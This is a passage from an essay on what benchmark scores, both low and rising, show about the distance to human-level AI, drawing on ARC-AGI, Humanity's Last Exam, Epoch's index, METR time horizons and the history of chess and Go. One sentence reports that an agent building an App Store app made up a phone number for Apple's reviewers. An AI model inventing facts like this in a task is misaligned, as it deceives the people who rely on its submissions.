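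This is sensible advice for anyone who wants a benchmark to last. But if designers follow it, a launch score of 3% mainly shows that they made the test as hard as they intended. They can even automate some of the search for questions with *AutoBencher* (2024), which looks for questions that give a dataset the properties they specify, such as being difficult for existing models.

People are probably also more likely to hear about tests that models do badly on. A designer who finds that current models already score 85% on a new test has little reason to publish it, and a journalist has even less reason to write about it. The tests that become famous for low scores would then be a biased sample of the tests people have tried, even if nobody had filtered the questions.

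ARC Prize openly describes the gap that its tests measure, between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI, as a moving target by definition. When AI learns to do the tasks in one version, the foundation looks for others that it still can't do. So once ARC Prize decided to make ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, it was predictable that AI would do badly on them at launch, provided that such tasks still existed.

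### What waiting adds to a launch score

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the launch score with what happens later. As before, human-level AI is "near" if it arrives within ten years and "far" if it does not. Suppose someone starts at even odds and expects a new hard test to turn out in one of four ways, with these invented probabilities:

| What happens to the test | Probability if near | Probability if far | Chance of "far" afterwards |
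|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes at launch | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| AI fails at launch, solves it within six months | 0.50 | 0.10 | 17% |
| AI fails at launch, solves it between six months and two years | 0.25 | 0.20 | 44% |
| AI fails at launch, has still not solved it after two years | 0.20 | 0.70 | 78% |

On launch day, all anyone knows is that AI has failed. The last three rows together give this a probability of 0.95 if human-level AI is near and 1 if it is far. The chance of "far" therefore becomes

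$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 51\%$$

That is a change of one percentage point. The test was likely to begin with AI failing badly and scoring far below people, whether human-level AI was near or far away.

If AI still hasn't solved the test two years later, the same calculation with 0.7 and 0.2 puts "far" at 78%. If AI solves it within six months, "near" rises to 83%. Most of the evidence comes from how long the test lasts after the launch announcement, because that is where the predictions of the two hypotheses differ.

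How long a test is likely to stay unsolved also depends on its design. A test that achieves something like Press's "-200%" could easily stay unsolved through two years of rapid progress. If the probability of that is 0.6 when human-level AI is near and 0.8 when it is far, then finding the test unsolved after two years raises the probability of "far" only from 50% to 57%.

A quick solution can be less informative than it looks for similar reasons. Scores on filtered tests tend to rebound, and developers may train a model on material made to resemble the test. If the chance of a solution within six months when human-level AI is far away were 0.25 rather than 0.1, a solution that fast would raise the probability that human-level AI is near to 67% instead of 83%. This matters for ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose from near zero in under six months.

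### When the choice of test is informative

This objection applies less to the original ARC puzzles. Chollet based them on a theory about learning and published them in 2019, so he could not have filtered them against models that came out years later. GPT-4 and its contemporaries did badly on them, but that failure was not guaranteed, as it is on a filtered test. The theory's prediction about future systems held for several years. Those low scores deserve more weight than o1's 8.3% on Humanity's Last Exam.

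Later versions have less of this protection, because the designers could see what newer systems got wrong. They knew from early trials, for example, that o3 was likely to struggle with ARC-AGI-2. A theory can still guide the choice of tasks, but a failure its supporters have already seen is weaker evidence for it.

A theory about what machines lack can also identify a real weakness but be wrong about how long it will last. One example is Winograd schemas, the common-sense questions on which BERT did worse than chance. Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed them as a test in the early 2010s. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to work out what "it" refers to, and the theory was that a machine would need knowledge of the world to do so. The theory was reasonable, and machines did badly for years. Then DeBERTa scored 96%, though it was nowhere near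 human-level AI. People now remember ARC better, partly because it lasted longer, so it would be a mistake to judge theory-based tests in general by ARC.

Another reply is that most of these tests have a human baseline, which Bowman's method for producing a score of zero does not require. His imaginary person who scores 0% in English depends on questions that careful people disagree about. Requiring that people do well on the test removes such questions, and those that remain show that some people can do something that AI can't.

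How much a human baseline adds depends on who the people are. The 90% on Humanity's Last Exam is for experts answering questions in their own fields, and probably nobody would score close to that on the whole exam. A model that scores 48% does worse than a large panel of specialists but would probably beat any one of them working alone. The ARC tests compare AI with members of the public, so failing them is better evidence that AI lacks something ordinary people have. But even with a human baseline, designers are still choosing tasks that AI fails. People can do an enormous number of things, and designers can keep picking the ones AI can't do until none are left.

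By Chollet's criterion, human-level AI has not arrived while any such tasks are left. How hard they are to find may be a better clue to how close it is. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a conversation from the AI research group Epoch AI, one speaker recalls that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which AI models started at zero. He says designers now have to be cleverer and will sometimes be wrong about which tasks AI can already do. He thinks good benchmarks are still possible but take more work to find.

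Humanity's Last Exam gives a rough measure of that work. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts stumped the models, or nearly one in five. This rate is arguably more useful for judging the models of late 2024 than their scores on the finished exam, because it also counts the questions they got right. It is rough because the contributors were trying to write hard questions and could adjust them after a failed attempt. Suppose specialists of the same quality tried to write a similar exam today and only one attempt in fifty stumped the best models. Initial scores on both exams would be close to zero, and only the count of failed attempts to stump the models would show how much AI had improved in between.

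## The view that benchmarks do not measure distance at all

Some researchers argue that no benchmark measures how near human-level AI is, however carefully its designers choose the questions. This objection is broader than the problem of filtered tests, which better selection of questions could in principle fix. If these researchers are right, passing and failing a benchmark are both poor evidence of the distance to human-level AI.

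*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms have odd themes, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", opens onto the outside world. Raji and colleagues think AI researchers make a similar claim when they treat a few influential datasets as stand-ins for general skill at vision or language, and high scores on them as progress towards flexible, general AI. But a dataset is finite, and its contents depend on what somebody chose to collect. Raji and colleagues set human-level AI aside, but it covers even more than vision or language, so the problem is worse for benchmarks meant to measure it.

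Nobody has a list of everything people can do, so nobody can draw a random sample of it or calculate how far off a benchmark's result might be. Defenders of benchmarks can reply that an opinion poll is a finite sample too, but a pollster can learn a good deal about forty million voters from a thousand because the thousand are drawn at random from a list.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argues against the assumption that skill at one task is a step towards general intelligence. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, and later the language model GPT-3, as such steps. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this assumption the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. One could measure exactly how high the monkey has climbed, but climbing won't get it to the moon.

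Mitchell uses the analogy against optimists, but it works just as well against pessimists, since a monkey's failure to climb a tree is no evidence of when somebody will build a rocket. The analogy assumes that today's methods are tree-climbing, though, which is part of the disagreement.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Mitchell also argues that the names of benchmarks mislead people. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers labelled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the label. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell finds the same problem in names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation". After machines beat the measured human score on that benchmark, a headline announced that AI had outperformed people at understanding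 language. But the benchmark covered only a narrow version of that ability, and a model can find the right answers on many such tests through statistical shortcuts.

Psychologists call the underlying issue construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. They needed the idea to study traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI, starts by separating claims about a criterion, such as "this model solves these puzzles", from claims about a construct, such as "this model can reason".

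The largest check on how well language-model benchmarks support such claims is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Then 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about these papers. Some of the results were:

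| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they test | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use random sampling for at least some tasks | 17.1% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Where papers did define the ability, Bean and colleagues judged nearly half of the definitions contested.

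This is better evidence of poor documentation than of poor tests. A benchmark may measure what it should even if its creators never argue that it does. The experts also agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper, and the review covers only papers published before Humanity's Last Exam and the two newer ARC tests came out.

In one worked example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid as a measure of school maths, but they call for more care when people use it as evidence of general logical reasoning. A test can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. Concluding from any dataset that human-level AI is decades away is a much bigger step than concluding that a model reasons badly, and few benchmark designers set out to support the larger claim. ARC Prize is unusual, since *ARC-AGI-3* states that the overall goal of the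 series is to measure the gap between current AI and AGI.

### Test scores and useful work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on what AI does in the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that benchmarks are useful for measuring progress in AI methods, but that people mistake this for progress in applications. Their example is the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10%. The exam mainly tests knowledge of the law, which suits a language model, and tests a lawyer's practical skills much less. It works tolerably well for people because those who know the law can usually learn the rest of the job, but a machine that knows the law may not be able to.

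*AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay from AI Snake Oil, argues that the gap between general ability and useful work varies enormously from one field to another. If so, no single formula can convert benchmark scores into distance from human-level AI. The essay also questions whether AGI is a milestone at all, on the grounds that no particular level of ability would transform the economy as soon as AI reached it. On this view, "how far away is human-level AI?" is a poor question as well as a hard one. That probably goes too far, because people can reasonably ask when AI will be able to do most jobs even if the economic effects take decades.

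Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can make AI look worse than it is, as well as better. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) may be able to do a job but still fail because a website requires it to prove that it is human.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore gave an agent one real task, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once when it could not find some credentials it had stored, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

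A single success shows that AI can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues report that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. They also note that project maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's automatic checks. The same benchmark can therefore overstate how well AI performs in ordinary use and understate what it can do with a little help.

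### Training for the test

A score can also rise because developers train a system on material made to resemble the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this:

1. A model generates new tasks like those in the benchmark.
2. It tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A reliable checker marks the answers.
4. Developers train the model on the reasoning it produced, then repeat the process.

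The method suits the ARC puzzles because a program can easily check whether a grid is right. In the invented puzzle from earlier, digits fall until they hit something. A model could generate versions in which they fall sideways, or pass through one colour and stop at another. A hidden puzzle about falling objects is hardly new to a model trained on millions of puzzles like these, even if it has never seen that particular one. Keeping the official test secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, unless the secret puzzles closely resemble the public ones.

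ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened to its first two tests, and its best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles store colours as digits, using an arbitrary code. ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the code. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that ARC material is well represented in the model. They think this helps it solve the puzzles, but they can't measure how much it helps or tell whether the material got there by accident.

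This is strong evidence that Gemini 3's training data included material about ARC, but weak evidence that its developers used the four-step loop. The puzzles had been public since 2019, so the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. The NVIDIA team that won ARC Prize's 2025 competition clearly did use the loop. It relied heavily on generated puzzles and reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a fairly small model.

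How long a test goes unsolved may therefore depend on how much effort people put into it. The first competition on the original ARC puzzles, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, the best of which scored about 20%. The 2024 competition offered over $1 million and drew 1,430 teams, the best of which scored 53.5%. The extra money probably helped. But the 2020 competition had already attracted many teams, and the 2024 entrants also had much better language models to build on, so it's impossible to separate the effect of more effort from that of better ideas. Outsiders usually don't know how much effort the big laboratories put into a test.

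Targeted training may still provide evidence about distance, depending on how human-level AI is defined. Chollet and colleagues say that today's methods can reliably automate any kind of task if the model has enough knowledge and gets feedback that a machine can check. If developers can train models to pass benchmarks this way, they can perhaps train them to do many jobs too. That matters if human-level AI is defined by the jobs it can do, but much less on Chollet's definition, because a person doesn't need a million practice puzzles.

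### Whether failing must be as uninformative as passing

In January 2026 an article from the University of Sydney argued that rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam did not mean that models were approaching human intelligence, because they had only got better at the kinds of questions in the exam. If that's right, do low scores have to be equally weak evidence that human-level AI is far away?

For the claim that a particular system is not human-level, they don't. Let *a* be the chance that a human-level system would pass a test, and *b* the chance that a system below human level would pass, perhaps after targeted training. A pass multiplies the odds that the system is human-level by *a*/*b*. A failure multiplies the odds that it is not by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). With some invented numbers:

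| | *a* | *b* | Effect of a pass | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI would almost certainly pass | 0.99 | 0.60 | odds × 1.65 | odds × 40 |
| Human-level AI might well fail | 0.70 | 0.60 | odds × 1.17 | odds × 1.33 |

Passing is weak evidence in both rows, because targeted training gets many lesser systems through. Failing is strong evidence only in the first row. In general

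$$\frac{1-b}{1-a}\le\frac{1}{1-a}$$

so if a human-level system would fail 30% of the time, a failure can never multiply the odds by more than about 3.3, whatever the value of *b*. For a failure to count heavily when a pass does not, the test has to be very nearly necessary for human-level AI.

Few tests are clearly necessary, meaning that a human-level AI would have to pass them. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, any fair test that people in general can pass is necessary. Humanity's Last Exam is not, since no single person could get close to full marks.

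Even with the ARC tests, the pass mark matters. People completed only 42% of their attempts at ARC-AGI-3's public games, so a system could fall well short of 100% and still do as well as most people. The format matters too. A blind person can't solve coloured puzzles on a screen, but that isn't a sign of low intelligence.

For distance in years, a necessary test tells us only that human-level AI can't arrive before AI is able to pass it:

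$$T_{\text{human-level AI}}\ge T_{\text{test}}$$

If human-level AI must be able to pass a test, it can't arrive before that test is solved. Solving one such test doesn't show that human-level AI is near, because others may remain unsolved. But nobody knows in advance how long a test will stay unsolved. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 might have ruled out human-level AI for years. Six months later, a model using custom software had scored 99.9%, so the test ruled out very little.

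### Scores that rise together

The main reply to this view is that scores on apparently unrelated tests tend to rise together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that scores rose across language, reasoning, coding and maths during 2025. This would be a strange coincidence if every benchmark measured only one narrow skill.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and the rest for safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. The rankings from two reasoning tests often agreed no more closely than those from a reasoning test and a knowledge test, although summarization tests were an exception to this pattern.

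They also tried to predict which questions each model would get right, first by giving the model one ability score for both tests in a pair and then by giving it a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one test was for reasoning and the other for knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were for reasoning. Separate scores therefore helped no more when the two tests were supposed to measure different things than when both were supposed to measure reasoning.

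Desai and colleagues present this as a validity problem, because tests with different names don't seem to measure different abilities. A defender of benchmarks can reply that the rankings may agree because they reflect a general ability, a possibility Desai and colleagues acknowledge. This agreement partly answers Raji and colleagues, because an arbitrary choice of tests matters less when most choices give a similar ranking. It also makes the comparison to the monkey in the tree less apt, since the skills seem to go together.

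A correlation between benchmark scores doesn't show that they measure general intelligence. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age, and developers could similarly raise many scores together by adding computing power and data. Desai and colleagues also found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

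Every benchmark in the study also had automatic scoring and asked for a single response, so the study did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's point about long, messy work. And agreement about which model is best does not measure how far that model is from human level.

The reply is weakest for tests that no AI can do. If every model scores zero, the test produces no ranking to compare with the rankings from other tests. Desai and colleagues checked for saturation and dropped four benchmarks on which the top model was barely ahead of the middle one. A test on which every model scores zero would fail the same check. The shared pattern therefore comes entirely from tests on which AI systems already differ, and it can't show whether scores on an unsolved test will soon rise with the rest.

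## The view that trends across many tests are the better evidence

A test on which every AI system scores zero can't show how fast AI is improving. Tests that AI can partly do are better for that, so some researchers judge the distance to human-level AI mainly by how quickly scores on many such tests rise. They treat a benchmark as an instrument with a limited range, much as the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* does, and an unsolved test as a reading outside that range. The mathematics comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

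### Why a test that is too hard measures so little

Item response theory puts test-takers and questions on one scale. Each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a right answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises around that point as ability increases. Setting *a* = 1 gives the formula used for the invented test on which a steadily improving AI scored almost nothing for a year.

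The theory also measures how much one answer reveals about ability. This quantity is the question's information:

$$I=a^2P(1-P)$$

Information is greatest when the result is a toss-up and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes predictable. A weighbridge for lorries can't show whether a baby is gaining weight, and a very hard question has the same trouble with a weak test-taker. With *a* = 1, the figures are:

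| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information per question | Typical error in measured ability after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.0066 | 1.2 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.2 |

A question that is five units too hard gives about 1/38 as much information as a well-matched one. A designer would need nearly 3,800 such questions to measure ability as precisely as 100 well-matched ones do.

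This is why the steady progress in the invented example looked like a long failure followed by a sudden success. When an AI starts five units below a test, the first two units of progress raise its score only from 0.7% to 4.7%, and the next three raise it to 50%.

Higher discrimination makes the problem worse, because questions that separate systems sharply near one level of ability barely separate them at other levels. With *a* = 2, a question five units too hard provides about 1/5,500 as much information as a well-matched one.

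### Putting 41 benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely gives a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that AI soon saturates a benchmark, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable. To get a longer trend, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the formula above with a whole benchmark in place of a single question.

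The method depends on models that have taken several of the same tests. For example, an old model might score 50% on an easy test and a new model 50% on a hard one, with neither having taken the other's test. A third model that took both might score 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. With *a* = 1, the third model is then two units above the easy test and two units below the hard one. The hard test is therefore four units harder than the easy one, so the new model is four units more capable than the old one.

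Epoch AI does this for all its models and benchmarks at once. It uses only the scores, not when a model came out or how much computing power went into it, so the rise it finds over time is not built into the method. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169. These scores can change. An earlier analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166. In Lee's separate scores by subject, GPT-6 Astra led in maths with 170, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

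Epoch AI puts the trend at about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

The same rate of progress can look fast on one test and slow on another. Epoch AI estimates that ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, are equally difficult, at 145.4 on the index, but scores rise much more steeply with the index on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that takes about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

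Any estimate of years based on a low score also depends on the test's slope. AI scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. If that is treated as an ordinary percentage and the test had ARC-AGI's slope, the best AI of March 2026 was about 28 index points short of scoring 50%, or two years at the usual rate. With WeirdML's slope, it was 74 points short, or more than five years. Nobody can tell which slope is right while all the scores are close to zero.

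This calculation also counts against the trend view. Even on the steeper curve, 14 points a year would have brought the score to only about 1% by September, but the actual score was 62.7%. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a far steeper curve than both of the other tests, or something more specific than general progress raised the score. An index can describe AI progress in general well and still predict poorly when a particular test will be solved.

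An index can show a change of pace, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, lists as one of the index's uses. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recently found such a change at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

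That explanation is open to dispute. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites two economists who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the change. But both sides are trying to explain a measured acceleration, which a test could not have shown if its scores stayed at zero.

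### The length of task that AI can finish

METR is best known for measuring the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, usually several times faster than a person would.

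METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
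4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the longest task that a model completes with probability *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Turned round, this gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

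This is the item response formula again. Ability is the logarithm of the horizon, difficulty is the logarithm of the human time, and β is the discrimination. If ability on this scale rises steadily, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and it has done roughly that. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
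|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every five months. Even people who follow this growth closely have underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that by early March, her January forecast for the end of 2026 already seemed much too low.

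The recent figures are very uncertain, though. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the next record, by Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its existing tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already acknowledged that few of those tasks were still too hard for the newest models. This is a ceiling effect, the reverse of the floor effect. People who rely on trends need a constant supply of tests that AI mostly fails, because they can't measure further progress without them.

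METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that growth was still exponential for some abilities, but that models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

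Critics also doubt that the time a task takes people is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, calls this a flawed premise, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. One of METR's own findings supports Marcus. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined how hard a task is for AI, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

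This weakens the trend less than it weakens any single figure. METR has found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, although the horizons differ greatly from one kind to another.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually mark. The people METR times are also new to the project, so they work more slowly than someone who knows it well. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a professional's normal day of work.

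AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own offices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Some of the gain may have come from employees giving the agents different work. Success also varied by type of work, ranging in one breakdown from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

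Naam draws a gloomier conclusion from similar data by requiring 80% reliability. He calculates that AI reaches that level on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long.

A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, or roughly two years at the rate in METR's table. If performance on real work improves that quickly, the gap implies only a modest delay. Naam argues that it improves more slowly, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew far less between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but the pace of improvement on real work is the right thing to argue about, because test trends help us judge how far away human-level AI is only if performance on real work improves at a similar pace.

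### The missing finish line

Predicting a date from a trend also requires knowing what score would count as human-level AI, and the ECI doesn't define one. Starting from 174 and gaining 14 points a year, AI would reach human level in about two years if the threshold were 200, and in about five and a half if it were 250.

No single number describes a person's position on a scale that combines many benchmarks, because people and AI find different things hard. In March 2026, ordinary people did far better than any AI on ARC-AGI-3, which would place them above the best models. The same people would get almost nothing right on Humanity's Last Exam, which would place them far below.

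Time horizons look more promising because they measure tasks by how long they take people. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every five months, it would reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, in about a year and a half, and a full working year in about three years. But it isn't obvious that either threshold amounts to human-level AI. A system could complete year-long software projects and still be unable to run a meeting, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

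When METR first published its trend in 2025, many readers took it to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts replied that the trend provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

People can agree about the trend and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference is how well they think benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI, and more benchmark scores alone won't resolve that disagreement.

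### Abilities that stay missing while the index rises

An index can only reflect abilities that its tests require. Epoch AI found a likely gap in the ECI's coverage in November 2026, when it gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

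Adding a test for the missing ability is of limited help. An index might combine 41 benchmarks, one of which requires an ability that AI lacks completely. If scores on the other 40 rise from 50% to 80% over a year while the last stays at zero, the index still goes up, and the formula accounts for the zero by giving the last benchmark a very high difficulty. Because the formula includes only one kind of ability, it can't distinguish a test that requires something AI lacks from one that requires more of the same ability.

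Epoch AI's rules for including models also favour tests that AI can partly do. A model enters the index only if it scores between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks. This rule is sensible because scores in that range are the most informative, but it means the trend mostly reflects abilities AI already has to some degree.

Someone who believes AI is missing an ability can therefore agree with this view that a score near zero is useless for measuring the speed of progress, and that AI is improving quickly at work that a program can check. But they would not accept that the missing ability must arrive on the same schedule.

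They can even use METR's formula to argue that as AI improves at other tasks, failure at an easy one becomes clearer evidence of a specific gap. With β = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed at a five-minute task more than 99% of the time. If it fails almost every puzzle that people solve in five minutes, lack of general ability is a poor explanation. GPT-3.5, with its 30-second horizon, would be expected to solve only 9% of the same puzzles, so its failure would not have been surprising.

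Such a gap could still be one of the differences between kinds of work that METR expects. If a model's horizon for visual puzzles were a thousand times shorter than its 12-hour horizon for software, it would be 43 seconds, and the model would normally fail puzzles that take people five minutes. That horizon might be growing as fast as the others, or not at all. To find out, researchers would need similar puzzles that take people five seconds, thirty seconds and two minutes, so that some are at a difficulty where AI's score can change.

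## How long earlier tests stood, from chess to FrontierMath

Games have a graded scale, which the visual puzzles lack, because a program can play opponents of every strength from beginner to world champion. In chess and Go, people could therefore see how fast AI was improving long before it could beat the best players. Many still judged its prospects by how hard beating those players seemed.

### Chess

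In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess programs played very badly at the time, but Simon and Newell predicted that same year that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose first-step fallacy came up earlier, was scornful. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) he argued that good chess players see at once which part of the board matters and calculate only there, whereas a program that can only calculate has too many possible moves to work through. Two years later Dreyfus lost to an MIT program called Mac Hack, but it was no better than a modest club player, and the ten-year deadline passed unmet.

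In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, would be "just as temperamental as people", and might prefer to talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It used purpose-built chips to examine about 200 million positions a second, and scored them with rules its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It couldn't play draughts or discuss poetry. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but a machine could beat the world champion without playing that way.

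After Deep Blue won a single game in an earlier match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that computer chess had become a sport, and compared it to geneticists devoting themselves to breeding fruit flies for racing.

Chess ratings would have given a much better forecast than arguments about the nature of thought. Mac Hack was rated about 1,500 in 1967, and Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, reached about 2,250 in 1983, a gain of about 47 points a year. At that rate, a machine would reach Kasparov's level, just under 2,800, in about 1995. It's easy to pick the right two points in hindsight, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a forecast of this kind in 1990 and expected the champion to lose by about 1998.

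### Go

After Deep Blue's win, people who thought chess had been solved by brute force pointed to Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so searching every line of play soon becomes impractical. Nobody knew how to write good rules for scoring a Go position either. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. The article suggested that such a win would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence.

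People also had a financial incentive to build a strong Go program. A Taiwanese foundation had promised more than $1 million for a program that could beat a strong young player, and the offer expired in 2000 with no winner.

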